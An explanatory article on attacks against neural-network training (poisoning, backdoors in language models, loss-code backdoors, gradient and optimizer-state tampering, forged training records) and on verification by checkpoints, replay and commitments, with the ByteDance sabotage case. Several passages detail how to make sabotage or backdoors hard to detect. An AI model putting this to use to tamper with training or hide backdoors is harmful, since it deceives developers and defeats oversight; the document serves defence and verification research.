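# Attacks on the Parameter Updates of Neural Network Training, and How They Can Be Verified Against

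## What happens in one training update, and where can it be altered?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output, such as the next word or a label. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A small network has thousands of them, and a large language model has billions. A training program starts with random values and changes all of them slightly, many thousands of times, so that the network's outputs come closer to those in a collection of examples. Each round of changes is a parameter update. An attack on parameter updates interferes with some of them, or with the record of them, so that the model or the account of how it was trained differs from what honest training would have produced. In verification, a second party tries to find out whether this happened.

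The trainer is the party that runs the training, and the verifier is the party that checks it. They may have little reason to trust each other. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with an organization that wants to adapt an open-source model to its own data and pays an outside company for the computing. The company controls the machines, the low-level programs that run on them and the data actually used in training, and the customer can see little of what it does.

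### The update written as a function

Training needs a measure of error. The loss is a single number that is high when the network's outputs are far from the desired ones and low when they are close. The gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Moving every parameter a little way against its entry therefore lowers the loss, provided the move is small enough. The learning rate, written $\eta$, sets how far to move. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would cost too much, so the program takes a small random sample, a batch, and uses the average gradient over that batch as an estimate. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD:

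$$g_t = \nabla L(w_t; B_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the parameters after $t$ steps, $B_t$ for the batch, $L$ for the loss and $g_t$ for the gradient.

Many training programs also carry information, called optimizer state, from one step to the next. With momentum, this state includes a velocity $v$, a decaying sum of past gradient steps. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) writes the update as $v_{t+1} = \mu v_t - \eta g_t$ followed by $w_{t+1} = w_t + v_{t+1}$, where $\mu$, commonly 0.9, is the fraction of the old velocity that is kept. Adam, another widely used optimizer, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square.

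Training also uses random numbers to set the starting parameters, to choose the examples for each batch and, often in image training, to decide how to crop or mirror each picture. A program generates these numbers from a single number called a seed, and using the same seed again produces the same sequence.

With all of this included, one training step is

$$g_t = \nabla L(w_t; B_t, r_t), \qquad (w_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) = U(w_t, s_t, g_t; h)$$

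where $s_t$ is the optimizer state, $r_t$ the random numbers used in the step and $h$ the settings, such as the learning rate. $U$ is the update rule. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the step as a function of parameters, optimizer state, batch, random numbers and settings. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, lists what a trainer must record to pin this function down: the loss function, the optimization method, the seeds, any penalty terms added to the loss, and the remaining settings. Add the starting weights and the indices of the examples in every batch, and the whole chain of steps has only one possible outcome, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

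Take a network with only two parameters, $w = (1.0, -0.5)$, and a loss of $0.2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which is lowest when both are zero. The loss stands at 0.25 and the gradient is $(0.4, -0.2)$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no momentum, the update is

$$(1.0, -0.5) - 0.1 \times (0.4, -0.2) = (0.96, -0.48)$$

and the loss falls to about 0.230. Now suppose that somebody flips the sign of the first gradient entry before the program applies it. The first parameter moves to 1.04 instead, the second still moves to $-0.48$, and the loss rises to about 0.262. Nothing about the pair $(1.04, -0.48)$ looks odd in itself. To see that it is wrong, one has to know the starting point, the batch and the rule.

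### Where an attacker can reach in

An attacker can interfere with a training update in eight places, listed from the function's inputs to its outputs: the data, their order, the random numbers, the code for the loss, the gradient, the optimizer state, the weights that the program writes back, and the saved checkpoint.

More people have access to the training data than to any other part of the update. Anyone who writes, labels, collects or stores examples can add or change some of them, and a trainer who scrapes the web takes examples from whoever publishes there. Data poisoning occurs when honest training on the altered examples produces a harmful result. A common aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes small language models that learned to answer questions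 such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggested a wrong city. But in a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" came before the question and the target answer agreed with the user's mistake. A model trained this way behaves normally unless the prompt contains the phrase.

SGD assumes that each batch is a fair random sample, but Shumailov and colleagues note that few people test or enforce this. They list the places from which an attacker could reorder the examples without changing them: the operating system that handles file requests, the disk, the sampling software, the distributed storage manager, and the part of the training program that loads data ahead of time. In a large run, different parties may control these components.

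The trainer usually controls the random numbers, since it picks the seed or runs the generator. A customer who specifies the algorithm and dataset but not the seed leaves the trainer in control of the random numbers.

The code that computes the loss can come from people who have no contact with the training run. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, showed that an attacker who alters only this code can plant a backdoor without changing the training data, watching the program run or obtaining the finished model. The altered code creates poisoned versions of the training inputs during training, computes a second loss on them and combines it with the ordinary loss, so gradient descent trains the model on the backdoor and its normal task together. A contributor to a shared code repository could do this. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) points out that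 even companies that train on their own premises with private data are at risk, because machine-learning codebases are large and complicated and the usual unit tests still pass. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, describes this route as having the widest range of victims.

The gradient exists only briefly in the machine's memory, after the loss code runs and before the update rule is applied. The machine's operator can replace it there, and so can an intruder with the same privileges. When several machines share a run, each worker computes a gradient on its own examples and sends it to the others, so each worker's operator can also replace a gradient. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested the sign flip from the example above on small networks. For each batch, they flipped the signs of a random share of the gradient entries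 just before the optimizer used them.

The same people can alter the optimizer state, as can anyone who can edit the file from which an interrupted run resumes. Researchers have studied it less than the gradient. Su and colleagues keep it as part of the evidence for their checks but exclude attacks aimed directly at it from their scope.

An attacker who can write to the memory or file that holds the weights can also overwrite them directly after the update. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that successful backdoor edits had to be orders of magnitude larger than the errors that arise when an honest party repeats the computation. A verifier who repeats the computation should therefore notice such edits.

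Altering a saved checkpoint changes the model if the run resumes from it. If the trainer keeps the checkpoint only as evidence, altering it falsifies the training record but leaves the model unchanged. The trainer writes that record and has plenty of time to falsify it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) observes that a trainer could simply present the final weights as the "random" starting weights. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) examines a subtler forgery, which leaves every checkpoint unchanged and replaces a recorded batch with another that has nearly the same gradient.

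### Why tests of the finished model are not enough

A customer can measure a returned model's ordinary accuracy by testing it, but these tests can miss a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The bank can test the program on applications it has held back, so the company can hardly lie about the error rate. But the company may have built the program so that a particular tiny change to the requested amount always brings approval. Random tests will almost never include that change, and the company can sell it to applicants.

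Searching deliberately for a backdoor works better, but not reliably. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a detector ranked prompts related to the trigger far above a random baseline in all eight backdoored models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's trigger scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models on its more variable task; the scanner has no formal guarantee. Khilar compared each suspect model's weights with those of its base model and recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker's training penalized the quantity Khilar measures, the method recovered no trigger, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

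For some networks, researchers have proved that a backdoor can be undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues considered a trainer who runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, this trainer can plant a backdoor in certain networks with one hidden layer that no efficient algorithm can detect, even given all the weights and the training data. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to deeper networks and to examiners with unlimited computing power. They used a different kind of backdoor, which gives its owner, for any input, a different input that the network maps to almost the same output. If the first layer compresses $n$ input numbers to $m$, no test can tell honest from backdoored models with an advantage above roughly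 $\sqrt{m/n}$. The proof requires a fixed random first layer and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and current language models do not meet these conditions. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies the idea to modern architectures, but its case for undetectability rests partly on a conjecture.

Even without a backdoor, a verifier cannot tell from the final weights alone how a network was trained, and so needs evidence from the training itself. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that two datasets with no example in common can lead to the same parameters. In the two-parameter network, for example, any batch with an average gradient of $(0.4, -0.2)$ moves the parameters from $(1.0, -0.5)$ to $(0.96, -0.48)$.

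### Checkpoints, replay and commitments

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters, and usually of the optimizer state, at one point in training. Developers of large models save checkpoints routinely. The steps between two successive checkpoints form a segment; Nguyen and colleagues use segments of 50 steps. A verifier who restarts from a checkpoint without the optimizer state can wrongly suspect an honest trainer. With a momentum factor of 0.9, a second honest step takes the first parameter of the example from 0.96 to about 0.886, but a verifier without the velocity gets 0.922. Nguyen and colleagues therefore record the weights, the optimizer state, the batch order and the state of the random image changes. Berghoff estimates that each checkpoint of a network with about 134 million parameters takes half a gigabyte for the weights and about as much again for the optimizer state. Checkpoints,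 data order, seeds and settings together form the training record, which Choi and colleagues call a transcript.

Replay means re-running a segment from its starting checkpoint and comparing the result with the recorded one. Repeating a whole run from a fresh random start would settle nothing, because two honest runs with different starting weights end at different parameters. Nguyen and colleagues measure the mismatch relative to the distance travelled:

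$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{w} - w_{\text{end}} \rVert}{\lVert \hat{w} - w_{\text{start}} \rVert}$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the replayed result and $w_{\text{start}}$ and $w_{\text{end}}$ are the recorded weights. For the step with the flipped sign, the replay gives $(0.96, -0.48)$ against a recorded $(1.04, -0.48)$, a gap of 0.08 after a move of about 0.045, so $e$ is about 1.8. An honest segment gives a value near zero but often not exactly zero: computers round, the rounded sum of many numbers depends on the order of addition, and that order differs between processors. The verifier therefore accepts any difference up to a tolerance. Since replaying every segment costs about as much as the training did, the verifier usually checks a random sample.

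Replay compares a run only with its declared procedure. If the declared dataset contains poisoned examples, or the declared code contains a malicious loss function, the replay reproduces the harm and shows no mismatch. Berghoff notes the same limitation in his own scheme, which can establish which data were used in training but not that the data were clean.

A trainer who learned which segments the verifier had picked could repair those and leave the rest false. A commitment prevents this by using a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. In practice, nobody can find two files with the same string, so once the trainer has published the hash of a checkpoint, the verifier can detect any later change to it. For a long run, the trainer can combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. The trainer hashes each checkpoint, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats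 this until a single hash, the Merkle root, remains. With four checkpoints whose hashes are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the root is $H(H(a|b)\,|\,H(c|d))$, where $H$ is the hash function and the bar joins two strings. To prove that the first checkpoint matches the commitment, the trainer hands it over together with $b$ and $H(c|d)$, and the verifier recomputes the root. With 1,024 checkpoints, the trainer needs to supply only ten extra hashes.

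Berghoff has the trainer sign the root digitally, and Su and colleagues have the trainer post its commitments on a blockchain after training. Nguyen and colleagues propose one root per epoch (one pass through the data), which would let the trainer delete most checkpoints during training, but their experiments did not include the ledger. The verifier must choose which segments to replay using randomness that the trainer could not predict when committing. A valid root shows only that the record has not changed since publication. A trainer can commit to checkpoints that no training step produced, and the verifier will detect this only by replaying a segment that contains them.

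## Who attacks training runs, and how are the attacks classified?

People interfere with training runs mainly to ruin or slow somebody else's work, plant a behaviour in the model, collect payment for computation they never did, or hide which data went into a model. The aim matters to a verifier because it determines what the attacker has to keep secret and for how long.

### Four aims and the people who have them

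A saboteur benefits from delaying a training run. An insider, such as an employee or intern with an account on the training machines, is best placed to do this. Large runs also fail for innocent reasons, such as faulty hardware or badly chosen settings, and colleagues will usually suspect these first. The saboteur therefore only needs to hide why the run is going badly. A volunteer who lends a machine to a shared run can do similar damage by sending bad gradients, without an account on anyone else's computers.

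An attacker who plants a behaviour in a model needs the training run to look healthy and the model to pass its tests. A hired provider is well placed to do this, like the company that trains the loan program in Goldwasser and colleagues' example. People who write training code or supply training data can attempt it with much less access. The behaviour has to stay hidden well after delivery, because an owner who discovers it can stop using the model or retrain it.

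A provider who only wants to save computation may not care what the model does. Suppose a customer pays $P$ for a run that costs the provider $C$ in computing. The provider skips a fraction $s$ of the work, which saves $sC$. The verifier catches this with probability $p$, and in that case the customer pays nothing. On average, skipping work is profitable only when

$$sC > pP$$

A provider who is paid \$120,000 for a training run that costs \$100,000 saves \$30,000 by skipping 30% of the work. A verifier who catches the fraud more than one time in four makes it unprofitable. The same calculation applies, on a smaller scale, to a worker who is paid for each gradient in a shared run.

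The same verifier would do little to deter a provider from planting a backdoor. If the backdoor is worth $G$ to the provider once the customer accepts the model, planting it is profitable whenever $(1-p)G > pP$. For a backdoor worth a million dollars, the verifier would have to catch it about nine times in ten. Fines and lost reputation lower the detection rate needed in both cases, but a rate of spot checks that deters a greedy provider can still be far too low to deter a hostile one.

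A developer under regulation may carry out every training step correctly and still want to falsify the account of the training. The law may forbid using some of the data, a copyright owner may be suing over it, or the developer may have broken a promise to remove one person's records. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed checks on training data with both regulators and customers in mind. This attacker holds the real run with all its checkpoints and can spend a long time on the forgery. The developer has not planted hidden behaviours in the finished model, so testing for them would not expose the forgery.

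These aims can also occur together. A provider could skip half the steps and plant a backdoor during the rest.

### The ByteDance case

The best-known public case concerns an insider. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had planted malicious code in its AI training system. ByteDance confirmed part of the story, saying it had dismissed an intern on its commercial technology team in August for malicious interference with model training (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*).

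ByteDance disputed the scale reported in the social media posts, which was more than 8,000 GPUs (the processors that do most of the computing in AI training) and millions of dollars in losses. The company called these claims "seriously exaggerated" and said that its online business, commercial projects and large models had not suffered. The headline of Rogelberg's article gives damages of \$10 million as a fact, but the article attributes that figure to the posts.

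According to Xu (2024), in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*, ByteDance alleged in an internal report dated 5 November 2024 that the intern had tampered with code in June and July to disrupt training tasks, out of frustration over how the team shared its resources. The company sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about \$1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, and a district court in Beijing accepted the case on 25 November. TechNode reported that, according to the company, the tampering had affected a research project but no official ones. Chen, in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, adds that the company complained of a significant waste of resources and that, according to an unnamed source, the intern had repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the investigation.

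凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that the court ordered former ByteDance intern Tian Keyu to pay the company 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, but rejected its 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology. An earlier report from the same outlet, *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), cites Bloomberg, which had seen a ruling that also made him forfeit his wages. Sources differ on whether those wages come on top of the 500,000 yuan. Tian says that the sum equals his three years of pay plus some of the company's legal costs. ByteDance appealed, and in mid-October 2026 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) reported that the appeal was still pending and the text of the first ruling had not been published.

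The two sides still disagree about what kind of attack it was. Tian gave his account in a podcast that October. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (杨, 2026) reports that he admitted using a GPT-written program to stop or freeze another intern's jobs about five times over roughly ten days. He said he did it because that intern had been shutting down other people's programs, and he rejected the word "poisoning".

Former colleagues then published a much longer list of accusations, which Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarizes while warning that it is one side's account. They allege that Tian tampered with two projects between March and July 2024. According to 虎嗅's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), they accuse him of altering the optimizer so that it moved the model towards higher loss, enlarging the steps while the logs showed normal values, and making the order of the data impossible to reproduce. A separate report by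 his accusers, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, also alleges modified checkpoints. According to 字母榜, no court has upheld the colleagues' accusations. Tian had not publicly answered the technical details when Z Finance published its article.

If Tian's account is complete, he interrupted training without corrupting any update, so the company lost time and computing but could trust the last checkpoint and restart from it. If the colleagues are right, some checkpoints from those months contain false updates, and nobody can tell which without checking them. The company's statement that the intern tampered with code to disrupt training is consistent with both accounts.

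The colleagues say they spent weeks debugging, but measurements of the training itself failed to explain the trouble. They say they found the cause after somebody noticed altered data-loading code on one machine and checked the access records to see who had logged in to it.

A later case ended in a criminal conviction, but it involved deleting files, which was evident without a verification method. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that an engineer surnamed Wang at a Beijing company logged in to servers his department had stopped using and ran a command to delete another department's files. The command ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it, destroying 89 terabytes of data, including training material and models, and halting the company's AI training. Investigators concluded that Wang wanted storage space for an acquaintance's model, which he had agreed to run on his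 employer's machines. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan, and a higher court rejected his appeal.

### Published classification schemes

Researchers have sorted attacks on training in several ways. The schemes differ mainly because their makers were trying to protect different people.

Nguyen and colleagues write for a scientist who must accept or reject another scientist's training run. The run must meet a specification, which fixes such things as the dataset and what the finished model must achieve. They consider trainers who violate it by using forbidden data, by tampering with an otherwise normal run, or by skipping training and submitting a fabricated result. Their experiments use one example of each violation: wrong labels, flipped gradient signs and invented runs.

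Under this scheme, an attack's class largely determines how a verifier should check for it. Flipping many signs pushes the gradient entries towards an even split between positive and negative, so a verifier can detect a strong attack from summary statistics alone. Those statistics can't distinguish honest training from a fabricated run that copies them from a genuine one, so the verifier has to replay some of the run. The classes overlap in some cases. For example, a trainer who computes nine-tenths of the steps and invents the rest has both tampered with the run and fabricated part of it.

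In the scheme of Nguyen and colleagues, the trainer posts a complete plan for each run before starting it, and only a departure from that plan counts as a violation. The verifier checks whether the run followed the plan, but not how the trainer arrived at it. Nguyen and colleagues also assume that the verifier follows the procedure, and they leave dishonest or colluding verifiers to later work.

Shumailov and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker must know the dataset or the model, and whether the attacker must change existing examples, disturb them slightly, or add new ones. Their own attack only reorders the examples, so comparing the dataset with a clean copy would reveal no difference. This classification helps someone securing a training system decide which permissions to withdraw. It is less useful for judging a finished run, because two attackers with identical permissions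 can leave very different traces.

Work on proof of training concerns ownership disputes, in which a company offers its training record as evidence that a model belongs to it. A thief who has copied the final weights therefore needs a record that leads to them, and can forge one by working forwards or backwards. Working forwards, the thief starts with data and computes real training steps, but has difficulty making them end at the stolen weights. Working backwards, the thief first makes up a sequence of checkpoints that ends at those weights, then looks for data that would account for each step. The difficulty is then making the steps match when a verifier recomputes them.

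Su and colleagues consider a customer and an outside company, and classify deviations in training by whether the verifier can detect them by recomputing the gradients. This limits what recomputation can guarantee, since it exposes a replaced gradient but not poisoned examples in the declared dataset.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud focus on two properties that a training record should have. It should be faithful, meaning that it describes the training that actually produced the weights, and unique, meaning that no record listing different data fits the same weights equally well. The argument of Thudi and colleagues implies that uniqueness can fail even when the trainer is honest. A regulator who wants to know what data went into a model needs both properties, while a customer who only worries about paying for work that never happened has little need for uniqueness.

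The schemes can be compared using the example of a developer who trains on pirated books and then reports training on permitted texts with nearly the same gradients. Nguyen and colleagues would class this as the use of forbidden data. In the ownership research, it resembles a backward forgery, since the checkpoints came first and the developer looked for data to fit them. The fact relevant to Su and colleagues' division is that the recomputed gradients hardly change. For Choi and colleagues, the record is unfaithful, and the developer could produce it only because the true record was not unique. Shumailov and colleagues' scheme is of little use here because it describes what an attacker does to a training run, and this developer falsifies only the record of one.

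### What the attacker alters and what evidence remains

Most of the distinctions in these schemes concern what the attacker altered or what happens when a verifier tries to replay the recorded steps. The table gives an example for each combination of the two.

| What the attacker alters | Replay gives a different result | Replay gives the recorded result | The verifier cannot replay |
|---|---|---|---|
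| Data, their order or the random numbers | The trainer uses other batches than the declared ones | Poisoned examples in the declared dataset | A data order taken from the clock and never written down |
| Loss code, gradient, optimizer state or weights | Gradient signs flipped just before the update | A malicious loss function in the declared code | Weights overwritten during a stretch with no saved checkpoints |
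| The training record only | Invented checkpoints | A listed batch replaced by one with nearly the same gradient | Checkpoints deleted or withheld |

The rows help an investigator work out who had the opportunity to attack. The columns matter more for choosing a verification method, since attacks in the same row can require different checks.

Take the sign flip from the two-parameter network, which moved the weights to $(1.04, -0.48)$ instead of $(0.96, -0.48)$. If the machine's operator flipped the sign after the declared code had computed the gradient, a replay exposes it. Now suppose that the machine is honest and that somebody has slipped a minus sign into the declared loss, making it $0.2(-w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. The gradient of this loss at the starting point is $(-0.4, -0.2)$, so the correct update is

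$$(1.0, -0.5) - 0.1 \times (-0.4, -0.2) = (1.04, -0.48)$$

The damage to the weights is identical, but this time the replay agrees with the record perfectly. Somebody has to read the code.

Replay can also fail to catch a developer who swaps batches. Suppose the forbidden batch had an average gradient of $(0.4, -0.2)$ and the developer lists a permitted batch with $(0.401, -0.2)$. Replaying the listed batch gives weights of $(0.9599, -0.48)$, while the recorded weights are $(0.96, -0.48)$. The mismatch $e$, relative to the distance travelled, is about 0.002. If the verifier tolerates a larger mismatch than that, the forged step passes, and replaying more segments does not help if the developer has forged them all equally well. Publishing a commitment to the data and their order before training starts would make the forgery much harder, because the developer would have to choose the substitute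 batches before knowing the weights at which their gradients must match.

Tian's former colleagues allege that he made the training program take its data order from the clock. This sabotage prevents a verifier from replaying the run accurately, even with every genuine checkpoint, because nobody knows which examples went into which batch. Replaying with other batches produces different weights whether or not anyone tampered with the gradients, so a mismatch doesn't show that anyone tampered with them. The verifier can still examine gradient statistics without knowing the batches, but only if the logged values are true. The colleagues also allege that the logs showed normal values while the real steps were larger. If so, those statistics would have misled the verifier too. Replay would be possible again if the training program recorded the index of every example as it used it, as long as the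 saboteur could not alter that list.

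## What does altering gradients, optimizer state or weights do to a model?

When a single trainer runs the whole job, an attacker inside the training program can in principle replace the model in one step. Plain SGD subtracts $\eta g$ from the weights, so an attacker who wants the weights to become $w^*$ only has to substitute the gradient

$$g = \frac{w_t - w^*}{\eta}$$

Moving the two-parameter network from $(1.0, -0.5)$ to $(5, 5)$ in one step at a learning rate of 0.1 takes a false gradient of $(-40, -55)$, about 150 times as long as the true one. Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2020) warned that a single unconstrained gradient could be enough for a successful attack, so *GOAT*, their system for outsourced training, limits the size of every gradient it accepts. Smaller changes are harder to notice, and their effects depend a good deal on the optimizer.

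### Flipped signs, scaling, noise and old gradients

Suppose the attacker flips the sign of each gradient entry independently with probability $s$. An entry $g_i$ keeps its value with probability $1-s$ and otherwise becomes $-g_i$, so its expected value is

$$(1-s)\,g_i + s\,(-g_i) = (1-2s)\,g_i$$

Flipping a tenth of the entries therefore removes about a fifth of the expected progress. Flipping half of them stops progress on average, and flipping more tends to raise the loss. In the two-parameter network, the average loss after one step is 0.234 with $s = 0.1$ and just over 0.250 with $s = 0.5$, against 0.230 for an honest step. The length of the gradient, which many training programs log, stays the same because a flip doesn't change an entry's size.

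Under plain SGD, scaling the gradient by a factor $c$ has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by $c$. The gradient of the example network is $0.4w$, so each unaltered step multiplies both parameters by 0.96. With $c = 10$, each step multiplies them by 0.6, so training speeds up. With $c = 60$, the factor is $-1.4$, so the parameters grow without limit and change sign at every step.

Adam largely cancels a constant scaling, but only after a while. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, set out the rule. Leaving aside a correction that matters only in the first steps, and a separate term that slightly shrinks the weights, it is

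$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad q_t = \beta_2 q_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{q_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $m$ is the running average of the gradient, $q$ is the running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient is $c$ times too large, $m$ and $\sqrt{q}$ are too, so their ratio doesn't change.

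However, the two averages adjust at very different speeds. Altenbernd and colleagues use the common values $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. Suppose the true gradient is steady and the attacker starts multiplying it by ten. After 17 steps, the updates are about 5.2 times their proper size, because $m$ has nearly reached its new level while $q$ has barely begun to rise. After 1,000 steps, they are still a quarter too large. If the attacker stops once both averages have settled, the error reverses because $m$ soon returns to normal while $q$ stays high. The updates are then only about a sixth of their proper size 1,000 steps after the attacker stops. An attacker can thus do far more harm under Adam by switching the scaling on and off than by leaving it on.

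Sign flips do not cancel in this way. They do not change the squared gradients, so $q$ stays the same, but they shrink $m$, and therefore the update, by a factor of $1-2s$ on average.

An attacker can also add random noise to the gradient. If the noise averages zero, so does its direct effect on the weights, but training can no longer settle at the minimum. When the noise in each entry has standard deviation $\sigma$, the loss of the two-parameter network levels off at about $0.05\sigma^2$ instead of falling to zero. This floor is roughly proportional to the learning rate. Under Adam, the noise also slows learning, because it raises $q$ from $g^2$ to about $g^2 + \sigma^2$. Noise three times as large as the true entry cuts the average update to about a third. Gradients in honest training are noisy too, since each comes from a random batch, so to an observer the attack may look like the trainer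 chose batches that were too small.

A stale gradient is one computed at earlier weights and applied to the current ones. A provider might use stale gradients to save money, because applying each gradient twice halves the number it has to compute. Under plain SGD, this is the same as taking half as many steps at double the learning rate. Longer delays make training unstable, because an old gradient can still point towards a minimum that the weights have already passed. The example network converges under honest SGD at any learning rate below 5. If every gradient is one step old, the limit drops to 2.5, and at ten steps it is about 0.37. Each of these gradients is genuine, so its size and signs look normal.

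### Why a false optimizer state outlasts the step

Momentum carries a single intervention into many later updates. Suppose an attacker adds $-\eta e$ to the velocity once, just before the program uses it to move the weights. If the later gradients stay as they would have been, the extra vector contributes to every subsequent step, each time at nine-tenths of its previous strength:

$$-\eta e\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = -\frac{\eta e}{1-0.9} = -10\,\eta e$$

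About half of this movement happens within seven steps and nine-tenths within 22. An attacker who edits the velocity in a saved checkpoint gets a factor of nine instead of ten, because the program multiplies the stored velocity by 0.9 before using it. In either case the machine computes every gradient correctly, so an examiner who checks only the gradients won't detect the attack.

In SGD with momentum, adding $e$ to a single gradient moves the weights as far as adding it to the momentum buffer. Under Adam, a small vector added directly to $m$ moves the weights about ten times as far as the same vector added to the gradient, because Adam multiplies each new gradient by 0.1 before adding it to $m$.

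Later gradients depend on the weights, so they do not stay fixed. In the example network, the displacement peaks at about $3.6\,\eta e$ on the seventh step, and later updates bring it back towards zero. The full factor of ten applies only in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

The effects of tampering with $q$ last even longer. If an attacker divides $q$ by 100 for some parameters, their next update is almost ten times too large, and after 100 steps of steady gradients the updates are still about three times too large. A huge $q$ shrinks the updates instead. When Altenbernd and colleagues corrupted gradients in a run that had no limit on gradient size, a single bad gradient made $q$ infinite, which reduced the update to zero and stalled training. They expect errors in the optimizer state to persist over several steps, but did not inject any there directly.

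Overwriting the weights has no such multiplier, so an edit $u$ moves them by exactly $u$. Whether the change lasts depends on the loss. In the two-parameter network, every later step multiplies the displacement by 0.96, so half of it is gone after 17 steps. Where the loss is flat, no gradient opposes the edit, and it can remain until the end of training. A large network also has many sets of weights with almost the same loss, and an edit may permanently push training towards a different one.

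A backdoor can survive further training if none of the later examples contains the trigger, because the loss then hardly changes along parameter directions that affect the model's output only on triggered inputs. Most parameters also affect its output on ordinary inputs, though, so continued training may weaken the backdoor by accident.

### What faulty processors do to a run

Processors sometimes corrupt updates without any attacker. In silent data corruption, a defective chip returns a wrong result without signaling an error. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to this kind of fault.

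Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Each pair ran the same training on the same data, using software that fixed the order of every operation. Healthy machines produced identical results, so any difference came from the fault. Some faulty machines produced individual values that were wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. But when the researchers reset the weights to the healthy machine's values after every step, the norm of the error in the whole gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the true gradient's norm.

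Ma and colleagues then let the errors accumulate while training a model from scratch. The faulty machines had nearly the same loss curves as the healthy one, but their weights drifted steadily away from its weights. One machine made no errors until step 450, and then its weights also began to drift quickly. The weights on most of the machines drifted at similar rates, though some machines made far more errors than others. The researchers conclude that an error mainly moves training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how fast the paths separate.

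They also used the faulty machines to train an existing language model, Mistral 7B, on sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the resulting models did about as well as the one trained on healthy hardware, and disagreed with its answers no more often than a model that had received the examples in a different order. But on one machine, the loss jumped near the end of training on a reading-comprehension set, and that model's accuracy was 0%, against 90.8% on healthy hardware. On other machines, similar jumps came earlier and training recovered.

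The same hardware defect can be harmless or ruin a run, depending on the training settings. In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) trained models on 12 faulty machines. At a learning rate of 0.0005, the worst final loss was 0.17% above the healthy result. At 0.005, which gave the best loss on healthy hardware, training on one machine diverged despite gradient clipping. When they started from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000 instead of from scratch, the worst loss at the same learning rate was 0.05% above the healthy result. With $\beta_2$ raised to 0.999 at the lower learning rate, half of the machines finished with a loss more than 0.5% above the healthy result. Someone who wants to ruin a run would therefore do best to attack early, while the learning rate is still rising and colleagues half expect trouble.

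Hardware faults occur unpredictably, so other researchers inject them. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped chosen bits in the numbers entering a processor's matrix multiplications while it trained small language models. Flipping the sign bit had no noticeable effect. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale, measurably harmed training, since one such flip can multiply a value by 65,536 or more. The sign-bit result fits the algebra of sign flips, where a tiny $s$ makes almost no difference, although the flipped numbers were inputs to a multiplication and not finished gradient entries.

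The harm rose steeply with the frequency of the faults. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 4.30 without faults, 4.33 with a harmful exponent flip in one step out of a hundred, 4.77 with one in every ten steps, and 7.38 with one at every step. In longer runs of 10,000 steps, with faults starting about once every hundred steps, the final loss matched that of an honest run roughly 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, a loss of about 30 to 40 steps per fault. Real processors fail much less often, as the researchers point out, but a saboteur can choose the fault rate.

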